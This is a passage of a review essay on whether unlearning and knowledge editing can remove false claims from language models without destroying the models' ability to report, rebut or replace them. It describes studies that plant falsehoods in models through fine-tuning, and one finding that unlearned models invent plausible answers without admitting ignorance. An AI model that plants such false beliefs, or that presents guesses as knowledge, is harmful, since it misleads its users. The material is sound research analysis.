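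The abstract prompts tested whether a model would connect the unnamed countries with real ones. Models rarely did this, but training made it slightly more common. The number of answers that named the real countries and reproduced the narrative rose from 0 to 43 of 27,720 for NATO, and from 40 to 68 for Taiwan. Some trace of the narratives therefore remained in the models.

### Reporting a narrative without endorsing it

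Attributed prompts are requests for a report, but LENS scores only whether the answer lends credibility to the narrative. A model could pass by summarising the argument accurately or by changing the subject.

The paper prints seven attributed prompts with answers from before and after training. Before training, all seven answers gave a recognisable account of the argument. Afterwards, most did not:

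| Model and narrative | Attributed answer after training |
|---|---|
| Gemma, NATO | Garbled: Russia "used this as a reason, though Ukraine had stated they wouldn't" |
| Lapa, NATO | Rebuts the argument instead of summarising it |
| Qwen, NATO | Calls the argument too simple without saying what it is |
| Gemma, Taiwan | Describes Taiwan's semiconductor industry |
| TAIDE-Gemma, Taiwan | Describes semiconductors and American support for Taiwan |
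| Lapa, Taiwan | Gives part of the argument, then disputes it |
| Qwen, Taiwan | Reports the argument |

The Qwen model in the last row reproduced the Taiwan narrative in 46 of 150 answers before training and 44 after. It could still report the narrative largely because the training had barely suppressed it.

When asked to summarise the narrative about NATO, Lapa answered (translated from Ukrainian), "Russia's war against Ukraine is the result of Russian aggression, not NATO expansion." That would be a reasonable reply to someone who asserted the narrative, but it doesn't explain the argument to a student who wants to understand and answer it.

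An answer can also pass while misreporting a narrative. Before training, when asked to compare stories of American abandonment with explanations based on shared security interests, Gemma described the fear that the United States would leave Taiwan to face China alone. After training, it said that such stories were about Taiwan's origin as a temporary base for the Republic of China during the Second World War, when Taiwan was actually a Japanese colony. The new answer no longer described the abandonment narrative and made a new false claim about what people believe.

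These examples can't show how often models lost the ability to report, but the figures in the table also suggest a loss. Before training, the labelling software classed 69 per cent of attributed answers about NATO as reproductions, slightly more than for direct prompts. Either the models endorsed the narrative just as often when asked only to explain other people's views, or the software counted many faithful reports as endorsements. The second is plausible because the software processed only the answer, without the question. "NATO's expansion made Russia feel encircled" is a report if the question was what commentators think, but an assertion if the question was why Russia invaded. If the software did make this mistake, part of the 66 per cent fall is lost reporting that LENS counted as successful suppression.

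The software's labels were imperfect even on direct answers, which are simpler. The researchers compared them with one annotator's hand labels for 381 of these answers. Of the answers the software called reproductions, the annotator judged that 74 per cent gave the narrative dominant credibility. The software found 76 per cent of all the answers that the annotator judged this way. Because there was only one annotator, the researchers could not check whether another person would have agreed. They also made no hand-labelled comparison for attributed answers, where telling a report from an endorsement matters most.

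Some of the training data may have directly penalised the model for reporting what others claim. Several of the direct prompts printed in the paper are about what people claim, including one about why "some people claim" that NATO expansion caused the conflict. The annotator's instructions for the forget set also covered answers that reconstruct a narrative without endorsing it. So some of the loss of reporting may have come from penalising reporting itself, rather than spreading from penalised assertions, particularly for Taiwan, where most of the printed direct prompts are about what people claim.

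A fairer test would grade each attributed answer twice, once for whether it states the argument accurately and once for whether it presents the argument as true. Makovska and Fletcher already have the prompts for this. The graders could be people who don't know which model wrote each answer.

### Scientific claims in two wordings

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested unlearning on claims from research papers. Its benchmark, SciUnlearn, has three sets of claims, from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. All the papers came from a public text dataset used to train the OLMo models, so those models had probably been trained on them.

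One claim is that training a multilingual model on English job titles makes it better at ranking the skills needed for English jobs and worse for jobs in other languages. For each claim, a language model wrote eight questions, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion–reason. In the last format, the tested model judges a statement, a reason for it, and whether the reason explains the statement. The researchers checked the questions against OLMo's answers and divided them into two sets. In the computer science collection, the sets have the same number of questions in each format, so they seem to differ in wording rather than format.

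They then unlearned one set and tested both. If a model had lost the claim, it should have done badly on both sets. If it had only learned to avoid certain answers to certain questions, it should have done badly on the trained set alone. These are some of the results when training used the first set:

| Model, claims and method | Correct on trained wording | Correct on other wording | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
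| OLMo, computer science, gradient difference | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| OLMo, retracted papers, gradient difference | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| Llama, retracted papers, gradient difference | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
| Llama, computer science, NPO with retain set | 94% → 70% | 78% → 86% | 65% → 63% |
| Llama, medicine, NPO with retain set | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |
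| Llama, retracted papers, NPO with retain set | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

In the first four rows, suppression was mostly limited to the trained wording. In the last two, it spread to the other wording, and general knowledge also declined. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress surface patterns, which fits most of their results. But there are exceptions even with OLMo and gradient difference. When they unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers, exact matches on the first set fell from 88 to 55 per cent, while the MMLU score fell by only three points.

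Some of those new errors may have been near misses. ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell much less, from 95 to 83. An answer to an assertion–reason question can match nearly every word and still be wrong about whether the reason explains the statement. The researchers repeatedly saw models judge the statement and the reason correctly but wrongly answer that the two were unconnected.

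The same problem affected claims that training was supposed to preserve. After OLMo unlearned the first set of computer science questions, it got 112 of 342 assertion–reason questions wrong on claims from related papers. Before training, it had got about 98 wrong out of all 1,060 questions about those papers, in all formats. So it had become worse at judging explanations of claims it still recognised. That could matter for misconceptions, because a good rebuttal has to connect the evidence to the conclusion.

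### What the wrong answers reveal

The paper prints the full set of questions for two claims. For each, one true-or-false question restates the claim, so the correct answer is "true", and another reverses it, so the correct answer is "false". If the researchers consistently put the restatements in the first set and the reversals in the second, a penalty on "true" could teach a model to say "false" whenever one of these claims came up. It would then get the first set wrong and the second right.

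OLMo's results fit this pattern. After unlearning the first set, it got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong and none of the 101 in the other. After unlearning the second set, it got 50 wrong in that set and one in the first. Guessing would produce about 50 errors in each. The paper doesn't say how it divided these questions, so this explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the true-or-false questions exaggerate how closely suppression followed the wording. The multiple-choice questions have no such pattern, and their gap was smaller, with 21 errors out of 138 on the trained wording and 9 on the other.

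The order of the options did not explain the losses. OLMo answered ten multiple-choice questions with their four options in all 24 possible orders. It got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 afterwards, so it hadn't just learned to avoid a particular letter.

After Llama unlearned the second set of questions about retracted papers using NPO with a retain set, it answered fewer than 2 per cent of them correctly. A model that had forgotten the papers could do far better by guessing, so Llama must have been avoiding the right answers or failing to give answers in a usable form. Neither behaviour is evidence that it had lost the claims.

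All these tests, like TOFU and WMDP, fail to distinguish recognising a claim from agreeing with it. Suppose a retracted paper claimed that a drug reduces pain. If the model answers "false" to a statement of the claim, SciUnlearn counts that as forgetting. But the model might remember the claim perfectly and know that the journal withdrew it, which is what a researcher would want.

The retracted papers are also the only part of the benchmark that comes close to false claims, but they are an imperfect substitute. A journal can retract a paper for plagiarism or problems with consent, so a retracted claim may be true. The collection has 141 claims from 91 papers, and few of these claims can be as familiar to a model as the idea that people use only ten per cent of their brains.

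Paul and colleagues also ran a small test closer to ordinary use, for which they wrote 50 open-ended questions about computer science claims. OLMo's average loss on the right answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, meaning that the typical token probability fell from about 0.25 to 0.075. Suppression therefore also affected free-text answers, but the researchers measured only the probability of a prepared answer. They did not ask OLMo to report a claim, say who made it or explain what was wrong with it.

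### When suppression spreads

Suppression spread to new kinds of prompt in most of the LENS tests, whereas in SciUnlearn it often failed to reach a second wording of the same question. One likely reason is that the two studies penalised different kinds of text. The LENS forget sets contained whole sentences stating a narrative, and an accurate report of the narrative needs many of the same words. Many SciUnlearn answers were just a single letter or the word "true", which contain nothing of the claim. Training can make "true" less likely after one particular question without suppressing the words the model would use to describe the claim.

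The researchers also chose their settings differently. Makovska and Fletcher picked stopping points using direct, attributed and contrastive prompts, which favoured copies in which suppression had spread. Paul and colleagues tried to keep the model from forgetting too much. For the first forget set, their listed settings for methods that use retain examples weight those examples three or four times as heavily as the forget examples. Neither group varied only the kind of answer penalised, so it's hard to say how much each difference matters.

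How strongly a model has learned a claim may also matter. Among the computer science papers, those with errors on both sets of questions after unlearning tended to have fewer citations than those with errors only on the trained set. Paul and colleagues suggest that a widely discussed paper leaves more traces in the training data, so a penalty on one wording disturbs fewer of them. If so, suppressing a famous misconception would tend to affect only the trained wording, and the model could still discuss the misconception but also assert it in other words. However, some of the pattern could arise because the analysis counts a paper as affected after a single error, and the papers with the most errors also had unusually many questions.

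When suppression spread across wordings, the damage to general abilities varied widely. Unlearning medical claims suppressed them in both wordings in Llama, but also lowered its MMLU score by 18 points. A developer who checked only the retain sets would have missed this, because accuracy there rose from 63 to 70 per cent on related papers and from 83 to 94 per cent on other content from the same papers. In LENS, Gemma almost stopped reproducing the Taiwan narrative under gradient difference, with little change in retained text. So wide suppression doesn't have to damage a model's general abilities, but it may still damage its ability to describe the target, which neither study measured directly.

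Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, measured something close to reporting, though with TOFU's invented authors rather than false claims. After making a model unlearn an author, they put a forgotten fact in the prompt and asked about it, so the model only had to repeat the answer. In one case, the prompt said that Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but after NPO the model answered that she grew up in Tokyo.

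Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the fact in the prompt, Gemma-2B scored 0.81 after NPO and Qwen3-8B scored 0.84. After RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, the two models scored 0.00 and 0.05. Qwen scored 0.97 after UNDIAL, which trains a model towards adjusted token probabilities instead of simply penalising the old answers. But UNDIAL also left more of the facts it was meant to remove, and Qwen still scored 0.38 without help from the prompt.

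This is a serious concern for fact-checking, where the user usually supplies the claim. For example, a user might ask, "My teacher says people use only ten per cent of their brains, is that right?" If unlearning has damaged its ability to use the text of the question, the model may not even be able to restate the claim it should be rebutting.

Peng and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding a third part to the training loss, alongside those for the forget and retain examples. It penalised the model when its answers to prompts containing the forgotten fact differed from the original model's. All the scores with the fact in the prompt then rose to at least 0.95. Recall without the fact in the prompt stayed low for RMU, but rose slightly for NPO, from 0.19 to 0.25 in Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 in Qwen.

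The same approach might protect reports of a misconception if the invented facts were replaced with prompts that attribute the claim to someone. But it would copy the original model's behaviour, including any tendency to endorse a myth that a user has just stated, so the developer would first have to check that the original answers were good reports. Such examples might also preserve the model's ability to restate the brain myth but not its ability to explain who believes it and why.

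## After a false claim is unlearned, can the model say what is true?

To rebut the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, a model has to restate the myth, say that people use virtually all of their brains, and give a reason to believe that they do. Penalizing the myth doesn't teach the model the correct claim or the reason. An answer of "half" or "I don't know" may count as successful forgetting, but it does little to help someone who believes the myth.

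The model needs a source for the true answer. A developer can add that answer to the training data, or hope that the model learned it earlier and will give it once the false answer is removed. That hope is reasonable for a famous myth, because the pretraining data probably contained many articles debunking it.

### Planting false facts and removing them

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model returns to the truth after unlearning false facts. The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's birthplace. Llama-3-8B initially got 66 per cent of them right. The researchers then planted false facts in the model and tried to make it unlearn them.

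GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. In one, Aaron Burr, the early American vice-president, plays defensive tackle, an American football position, for the Miami Heat basketball team. The researchers trained the model on these passages, in which each false fact appeared about 60 times. They also made versions that mixed in true but unrelated facts, such as facts about the Sydney Opera House. To their surprise, the added facts made the false ones more damaging.

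For unlearning, they used the false passages as the forget set and ordinary web text as the retain set. The retain set had no information about the 50 people, so any correct answer had to come from the model itself. They compared gradient ascent, NPO and KL divergence, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model. The table shows the percentage of facts each model got right. The figure at the start was 66 per cent.

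| Unrelated facts per passage | After corruption | Gradient ascent | KL divergence | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 49 | 62 | 63 |
| 5 | 51 | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| 10 | 49 | 33 | 42 | 63 |
| 15 | 50 | 35 | 48 | 64 |
| 20 | 46 | 35 | 42 | 63 |
| 25 | 44 | 38 | 45 | 64 |

NPO brought the model almost back to its original accuracy. For example, the corrupted model called Burr a musician and a Swiss citizen, but after NPO it called him a lawyer and an American. Gradient ascent left the model less accurate than it was after corruption.

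A test of forgetting alone would have missed most of this difference. The corrupted model got some questions wrong that the original model had got right. With 20 unrelated facts per passage, gradient ascent changed 88 per cent of these wrong answers and NPO changed 94 per cent. But NPO restored a correct answer to 73 per cent of the questions, while gradient ascent did so for only 21 per cent and replaced one wrong answer with another for 66 per cent. Gradient ascent also lost about a third of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, while NPO lost 4 per cent. For example, the corrupted model still answered correctly that Mandela was born in Mvezo, but after gradient ascent it answered Johannesburg.

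Rezaei and colleagues compared the probabilities of three groups of answers: those the original model gave, those the corrupted model gave, and other plausible ones. Gradient ascent and NPO both lowered the probability of the corrupted answers to about its level in the original model. The original answers regained their high probability under NPO, but they gained little under gradient ascent, which made the other plausible answers more likely instead. Both methods take the same first step, so the difference must develop later, perhaps because gradient ascent keeps training against the false answer after the model has stopped giving it, and this damages the true answer as well.

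### When the truth does not come back

Even NPO worked best on the kinds of fact that the original model knew well. It usually restored the correct answers about people's citizenship and languages, but it usually failed to do so for their awards and causes of death, where the model tended to drop the false answer and make another mistake. If misconceptions behave similarly, a model is most likely to give the true answer after unlearning when it had already learned that answer thoroughly, and least likely to when the misconception is obscure and few people have corrected it.

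None of the three methods worked after a messier kind of corruption. The researchers replaced common names in thousands of Wikipedia-based passages with the names of five target people. In one resulting passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau takes a break from music in 2010. Accuracy on questions about the five people fell from 67 to 31 per cent, and no method raised it above 32. The passages gave no one false answer that training could push away from. Much misleading writing about the brain also lacks one, because it hints at untapped powers without giving a figure.

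The contrast between the methods is also less firm than the main results suggest. With Mistral 7B, NPO raised accuracy from 35 to 42 per cent, less than halfway back to the original 52. And when the researchers used different prompts to write the Llama passages, gradient ascent did help. For the passages with the most unrelated facts, it raised accuracy from 40 to 53 per cent, though NPO raised it to 62.

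One reason to think these planted facts were easier to undo than a real misconception is that the researchers planted them using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Deleting the added weights would therefore have restored the original knowledge exactly. A model that learned the brain myth in pretraining has no such earlier state to return to.

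The second reason is that training on the planted falsehoods seems to have given the model a general tendency to answer certain kinds of question wrongly. In one test, the researchers planted falsehoods about only 25 of the 50 people. Accuracy fell by 18 points for those 25 and by 15 points for the others, even though the training data contained nothing false about them. Some of NPO's success may therefore have come from removing this tendency rather than from correcting individual facts.

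### Climate falsehoods

Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on claims that people actually make, in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*. They gathered true and false claims about climate change from two existing collections, wrote a question for each, and trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on the false answers. When asked about melting ice and sea levels, the resulting model answered that the sea had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993. The real figure is about 100 millimetres.

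The researchers tried to repair this model by fine-tuning it on true answers, by unlearning the false ones, or by retrieval, which finds relevant true claims and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared each reply with the claim behind the question and labelled it the same, contradictory or merely different. The table shows percentages for questions based on true claims in the two middle columns and false claims in the last two.

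| Model | States the truth | Contradicts the truth | Repeats the falsehood | Contradicts the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 63.5 |
| Trained on falsehoods | 31.4 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Repaired by retrieval | 59.4 | 22.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 |
| **All weights updated** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 59.2 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 59.5 |
| Gradient difference | 41.1 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 54.1 |
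| Gradient ascent | 24.2 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 54.1 |
| **Low-rank updates only** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.8 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 54.7 |
| Gradient difference | 32.7 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 54.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.1 | 39.3 | 24.3 | 54.1 |
| KL divergence | 21.7 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 50.7 |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning reduces harmful output better than fine-tuning does. This is true of gradient difference, which left the model repeating fewer falsehoods and contradicting the truth less often. But the fine-tuned model stated the truth 59 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent after gradient difference. Low-rank updates widened the gap between suppressing falsehoods and telling the truth. Gradient difference with low-rank updates cut repeated falsehoods to 10 per cent, slightly below the original model's rate, but the model stated the truth in only a third of its replies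 to the other questions.

The last column comes closest to measuring rebuttal, because it counts replies that contradict the falsehood. Compared with the model trained on falsehoods, fine-tuning reduced repetition by 15.5 points and increased contradiction by 12.9, so most of the drop in repetition was matched by a rise in contradiction. Gradient difference reduced repetition by 20.9 points but increased contradiction by only 7.5. Most of its drop was matched by a rise in replies that neither repeated nor contradicted the falsehood, which would not correct someone who believed it.

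The results for Llama 3 were more favourable to unlearning. Gradient difference, this time using only low-rank updates, cut repeated falsehoods to 3.4 per cent, and the model again contradicted falsehoods at its original rate of 65.5 per cent. Fine-tuning still did better at stating the truth, by 58 per cent to 42. With gradient ascent, the model contradicted only 11 per cent of the falsehoods.

Some of the labels behind these figures are doubtful. One of the two collections recorded only whether a statement agreed that climate change is a serious concern. The researchers relabelled agreement as true and disagreement as false, so part of the test measures the model's stance on climate change.

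As in RESTOR, the models had learned about the subject from ordinary text before they were trained on the planted falsehoods. Fore and colleagues suggest that unlearning worked better here than for invented authors because the model could "fall back" on what it already knew about the climate. If a model learned a misconception in pretraining, the knowledge it falls back on may include that misconception.

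### Falsehoods that move between languages

A model may also tell the truth in one language and repeat the falsehood in another. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, inserted a falsehood into each of 100 news stories. In a story about an exhibition of AI art in New York, for example, they added that some works contained subliminal messages. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B on true English articles mixed with false ones in one of nine languages, and the copies also repeated the falsehoods when questioned in the other languages.

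They then applied gradient difference, with the true stories as the retain set. When the falsehoods had been in English, unlearning them in English removed 94 per cent of the false replies, whatever the language of the question. Unlearning in English worked much less well when the falsehoods had been in another language. The table shows how the number of false replies changed in those experiments. The high-resource languages, which have a lot of text, are German, French, Chinese and Russian, and the low-resource ones are Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

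| Language of the forget set | Asked in English | Asked in the falsehood's language | Asked in other high-resource languages | Asked in other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55%, then no further progress | −63% | Smaller falls, some rises |
| The falsehood's own | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the falsehood's own | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

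The mixture also did the least damage to general ability. On translated maths and science questions, unlearning in the falsehood's own language cut accuracy in English from 92 to 67 per cent, but the mixture left it at 92. Lu and Koehn's explanation is that unlearning in one language can push the false information away from that language without removing it. So a developer who checks a repaired model only in English could easily miss that it still repeats, in Hausa, the myth that people use a tenth of their brains.

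This study counted only falsehoods, so it can't show whether the model stated the truth instead. The omission matters more because many of the questions presuppose the falsehood. One question was what "controversial discovery" people had made about the works in the art exhibition. The best reply is that there was no such discovery. But the grader's instructions were to look for the false information in each reply, partly by its keywords, so it might have counted a rebuttal that mentioned subliminal messages as a false reply, while a reply about something else would have passed.

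### Inventing an answer or admitting ignorance

A model that has unlearned a false claim and can't produce the true one could at least say that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest only if the model consistently admits what it no longer knows. By their standard, a plausible invented answer is worse than "I don't know" because it misleads the user. Their tests concerned hazardous biology, where the aim is for the model not to know the answer.

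Unlearned models rarely declined to answer, even when they lacked the knowledge. The original model declined 1.9 per cent of the biology questions, and it declined 1.4 per cent after RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states. RMU had removed much of the knowledge needed to answer, so the model was mostly making things up. A model that did the same after unlearning the brain myth would produce new myths, such as that people use half of their brains, and users could not tell that it was guessing.

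Training the RMU model to say "I don't know" raised its refusal rate to 63 per cent, but the model abandoned many of these refusals when the researchers asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. It refused and then stood by the refusal on only 26 per cent of questions. This weakness matters for rebuttals too, because people who believe a myth often push back.

The researchers' remedy, ReVa, changes the model's hidden states. They took 20 prompts that the RMU model had refused, extracted a direction associated with refusal, and trained the model to move its hidden states in that direction for text in the forget set. The initial refusal rate was then 61 per cent, and the rate after the second question was 45 per cent. When they started from BLUR, a variant of RMU, the two rates were 64 and 63 per cent.

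For a misconception, even a consistent "I don't know" is only a fallback. It keeps the model from inventing a second falsehood, but the user learns nothing about the first. Moving the model's hidden states towards refusal whenever the myth appears could also stop the model from giving a correct answer it retains.

### Losing the facts around the target

A rebuttal usually depends on facts other than the one in dispute. The case against the brain myth relies on evidence from brain injuries and scans, and unlearning may damage the model's knowledge of that evidence even if it still answers "virtually all of it". In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage, again with harmful text and biology rather than false claims. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the forget set doesn't answer and that the model answered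 well before unlearning but answers badly afterward.

To find such holes, they had a language model write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If a forgotten text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish. None of the original models' answers got a 1.

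| Unlearning method | Average grade, before and after | Answers graded 1 after unlearning | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, keeping retained predictions close to the original | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set and random wrong answers | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO with a retain set | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
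| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The damage hardly showed in scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After RMU, for example, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to other sciences. The researchers also trained another model to search for harmless questions that each unlearned model would fail on, and up to 98.7 per cent of the answers to the questions it found got the lowest grade. Because those questions were chosen for producing failures, the figure shows that bad failures exist but is little guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one.

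The first three methods in the table used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as their retain set. TruthfulQA scores rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points for all three, while answers to neighbouring questions got much worse. This should worry anyone who works on misconceptions, because a developer who put correct answers to well-known myths in the retain set and then tested the model on the same myths could see an improvement even if the model had lost the facts needed to support those answers.

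Repairing the holes proved difficult. Fine-tuning one unlearned model on the questions it had failed eliminated the lowest grades on neighbouring questions, but harmful replies returned, at rates of 10 per cent with one loss function and 90 per cent with another. The researchers then added failed questions to the retain set and restarted the unlearning. This kept harmful replies at zero and cut the lowest grades from 38.5 to 8.1 per cent. In the next round, with a new batch of failed questions, the lowest grades rose to 65.2 per cent, then fell to 27.6 per cent in the round after that. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images, and counts a refusal to answer a harmless question as a hole.

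None of these studies graded rebuttals. Lu and Koehn's leading questions would be a good starting point. A grader could check whether the reply denies the false premise, what claim it offers instead, and whether the supporting facts are right. For the brain myth, the question could be "Why did evolution leave nine-tenths of the brain unused?" A model that had only forgotten the figure might well make up a reason instead of rejecting the premise.

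## Does editing in a correction erase the old belief?

Unlearning makes a model less likely to give a false answer but usually doesn't supply a replacement. Knowledge editing does, through a targeted change to the weights that replaces one stored claim with another. A developer could use it to change "ten per cent" to "virtually all" in a model that repeats the brain myth. But if the edit overwrote the old answer, the model would state the fact correctly and be unable to describe the common misconception.

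### Writing a fact into one layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its city, and Seattle. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts, they ran each sentence through the model three times, the first time normally. In the second run, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

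ROME treats one weight matrix in that MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that stands for the subject. Multiplying it by W gives a value, another list of numbers, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Choose the key, k\*.** Put the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the keys at the name's last token.
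2. **Choose the new value, v\*.** Search for a list of numbers that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. An extra term keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. **Change W so that k\* produces v\*.** The formula is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C measures how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that other subjects use heavily. The change is called "rank one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

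For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by (v\* − Wk\*) times this fraction:

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to zero for unrelated ones. But in "Many people believe that the human brain...", the subject is still the brain, so its key is probably close to k\* and nearly the whole edit applies. ROME's random opening texts make this more likely, because they are meant to make the edit work regardless of the words before the subject, and those words often mark a sentence as a report. If an edited model can still distinguish a report from an assertion, it must do so in later layers, where it combines the new value with the rest of the sentence.

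### Editing many facts

MEMIT (2023), ROME's successor, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) explains that MEMIT chooses new weights that keep the outputs for unedited keys close to what they were and bring the outputs for edited keys close to their new values.

MEMIT performs poorly when edits are made one after another. In a comparison in *LadderEdit* (2026), it scored 0.03 out of 1 for reliability after 100 successive edits to Llama 3. AlphaEdit (2025), which restricts each change to directions that should leave preserved knowledge alone, scored 0.91. AlphaEdit has since become a standard baseline, but it also degrades as edits accumulate. Its score for leaving unrelated facts intact fell from 0.94 after 100 edits to 0.56 after 1,000.

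RLSEdit, a newer method from *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), preserved Llama 3's general abilities better than AlphaEdit did over 10,000 edits. WISE, another newer method, keeps edited facts in a side memory and leaves the main memory unchanged, according to *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026). A developer with many myths to correct would probably choose one of these methods over ROME or MEMIT.

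### Four questions for an edited model

Suppose that an edit has changed the model's answer about the brain. Four questions would show what else has changed:

| Question | Good answer | Do the usual scores cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| How much of their brains do people use? | Virtually all of it | Yes |
| Could someone lose half their brain and not notice? | No | Partly |
| What did many people use to believe about this? | That we use only ten per cent | No |
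| Why is "ten per cent" wrong? | Damage to almost any part of the brain impairs some ability | No |

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) lists the usual scores as edit success, generalisation and locality. Edit success covers direct questions about the new fact, generalisation covers paraphrases and related contexts, and locality covers unrelated facts that should stay the same. None of these scores covers a report of the old answer, which is neither a paraphrase of the new fact nor unrelated to it. Researchers have built separate tests for the second question and for something close to the third, but none of the editing studies in this section graded an answer to the fourth.

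### What follows from the new fact

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested the consequences, or "ripple effects", of an edit. If a footballer changes teams, for example, his league and country of residence may also change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes to existing facts, half of them about popular subjects. It has six kinds of test. The examples here use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, and the scores are percentages for GPT-2.

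| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is now the brother's sibling | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition through the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Aliases | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | At least 86.8 in all settings | At least 86.8 in all settings |
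| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | Varied widely | Varied widely |

These scores are low even though the researchers counted only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. On Llama, just putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME.

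Newer editing methods still do worse than adding the new fact to the prompt. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reran the RippleEdits benchmark on Qwen2.5-7B with its own scoring. ROME scored 0.15, AlphaEdit 0.17 and WISE 0.14, while retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.44.

I would hesitate to apply these numbers directly to a correction, though, because half of the benchmark's edits replace a truth with a falsehood.

 

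Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that such edits conflict with the rest of what a model has learned. If an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, for instance, questions about European football no longer make sense. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on false edits to well-documented facts, it answered only 17.86 per cent of related questions correctly. By contrast, what a model has learned about strokes and brain scans already supports the correction to the brain myth, "virtually all", so the model may answer related questions correctly even without the edit.

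### Facts that used to be true

The closest test of statements like "people used to believe..." uses outdated facts. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) edited successive facts into GPT-J, such as the names of American presidents, then asked it about both the current fact and the former one. They also tried a remedy called METO, which edits in the old and new facts together, each with its dates, and trains the model to predict the dates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a single update.

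| Method | Current fact | Former fact, with its dates | Former fact, as "the previous one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

ROME's edits were almost perfect by the usual scores, but the edited model could hardly ever name the previous president. The comparison has no scores for the unedited model, so some of these failures may predate the editing. In a later test on Llama 3, the unedited model correctly answered only 15.7 per cent of dated questions about former facts.

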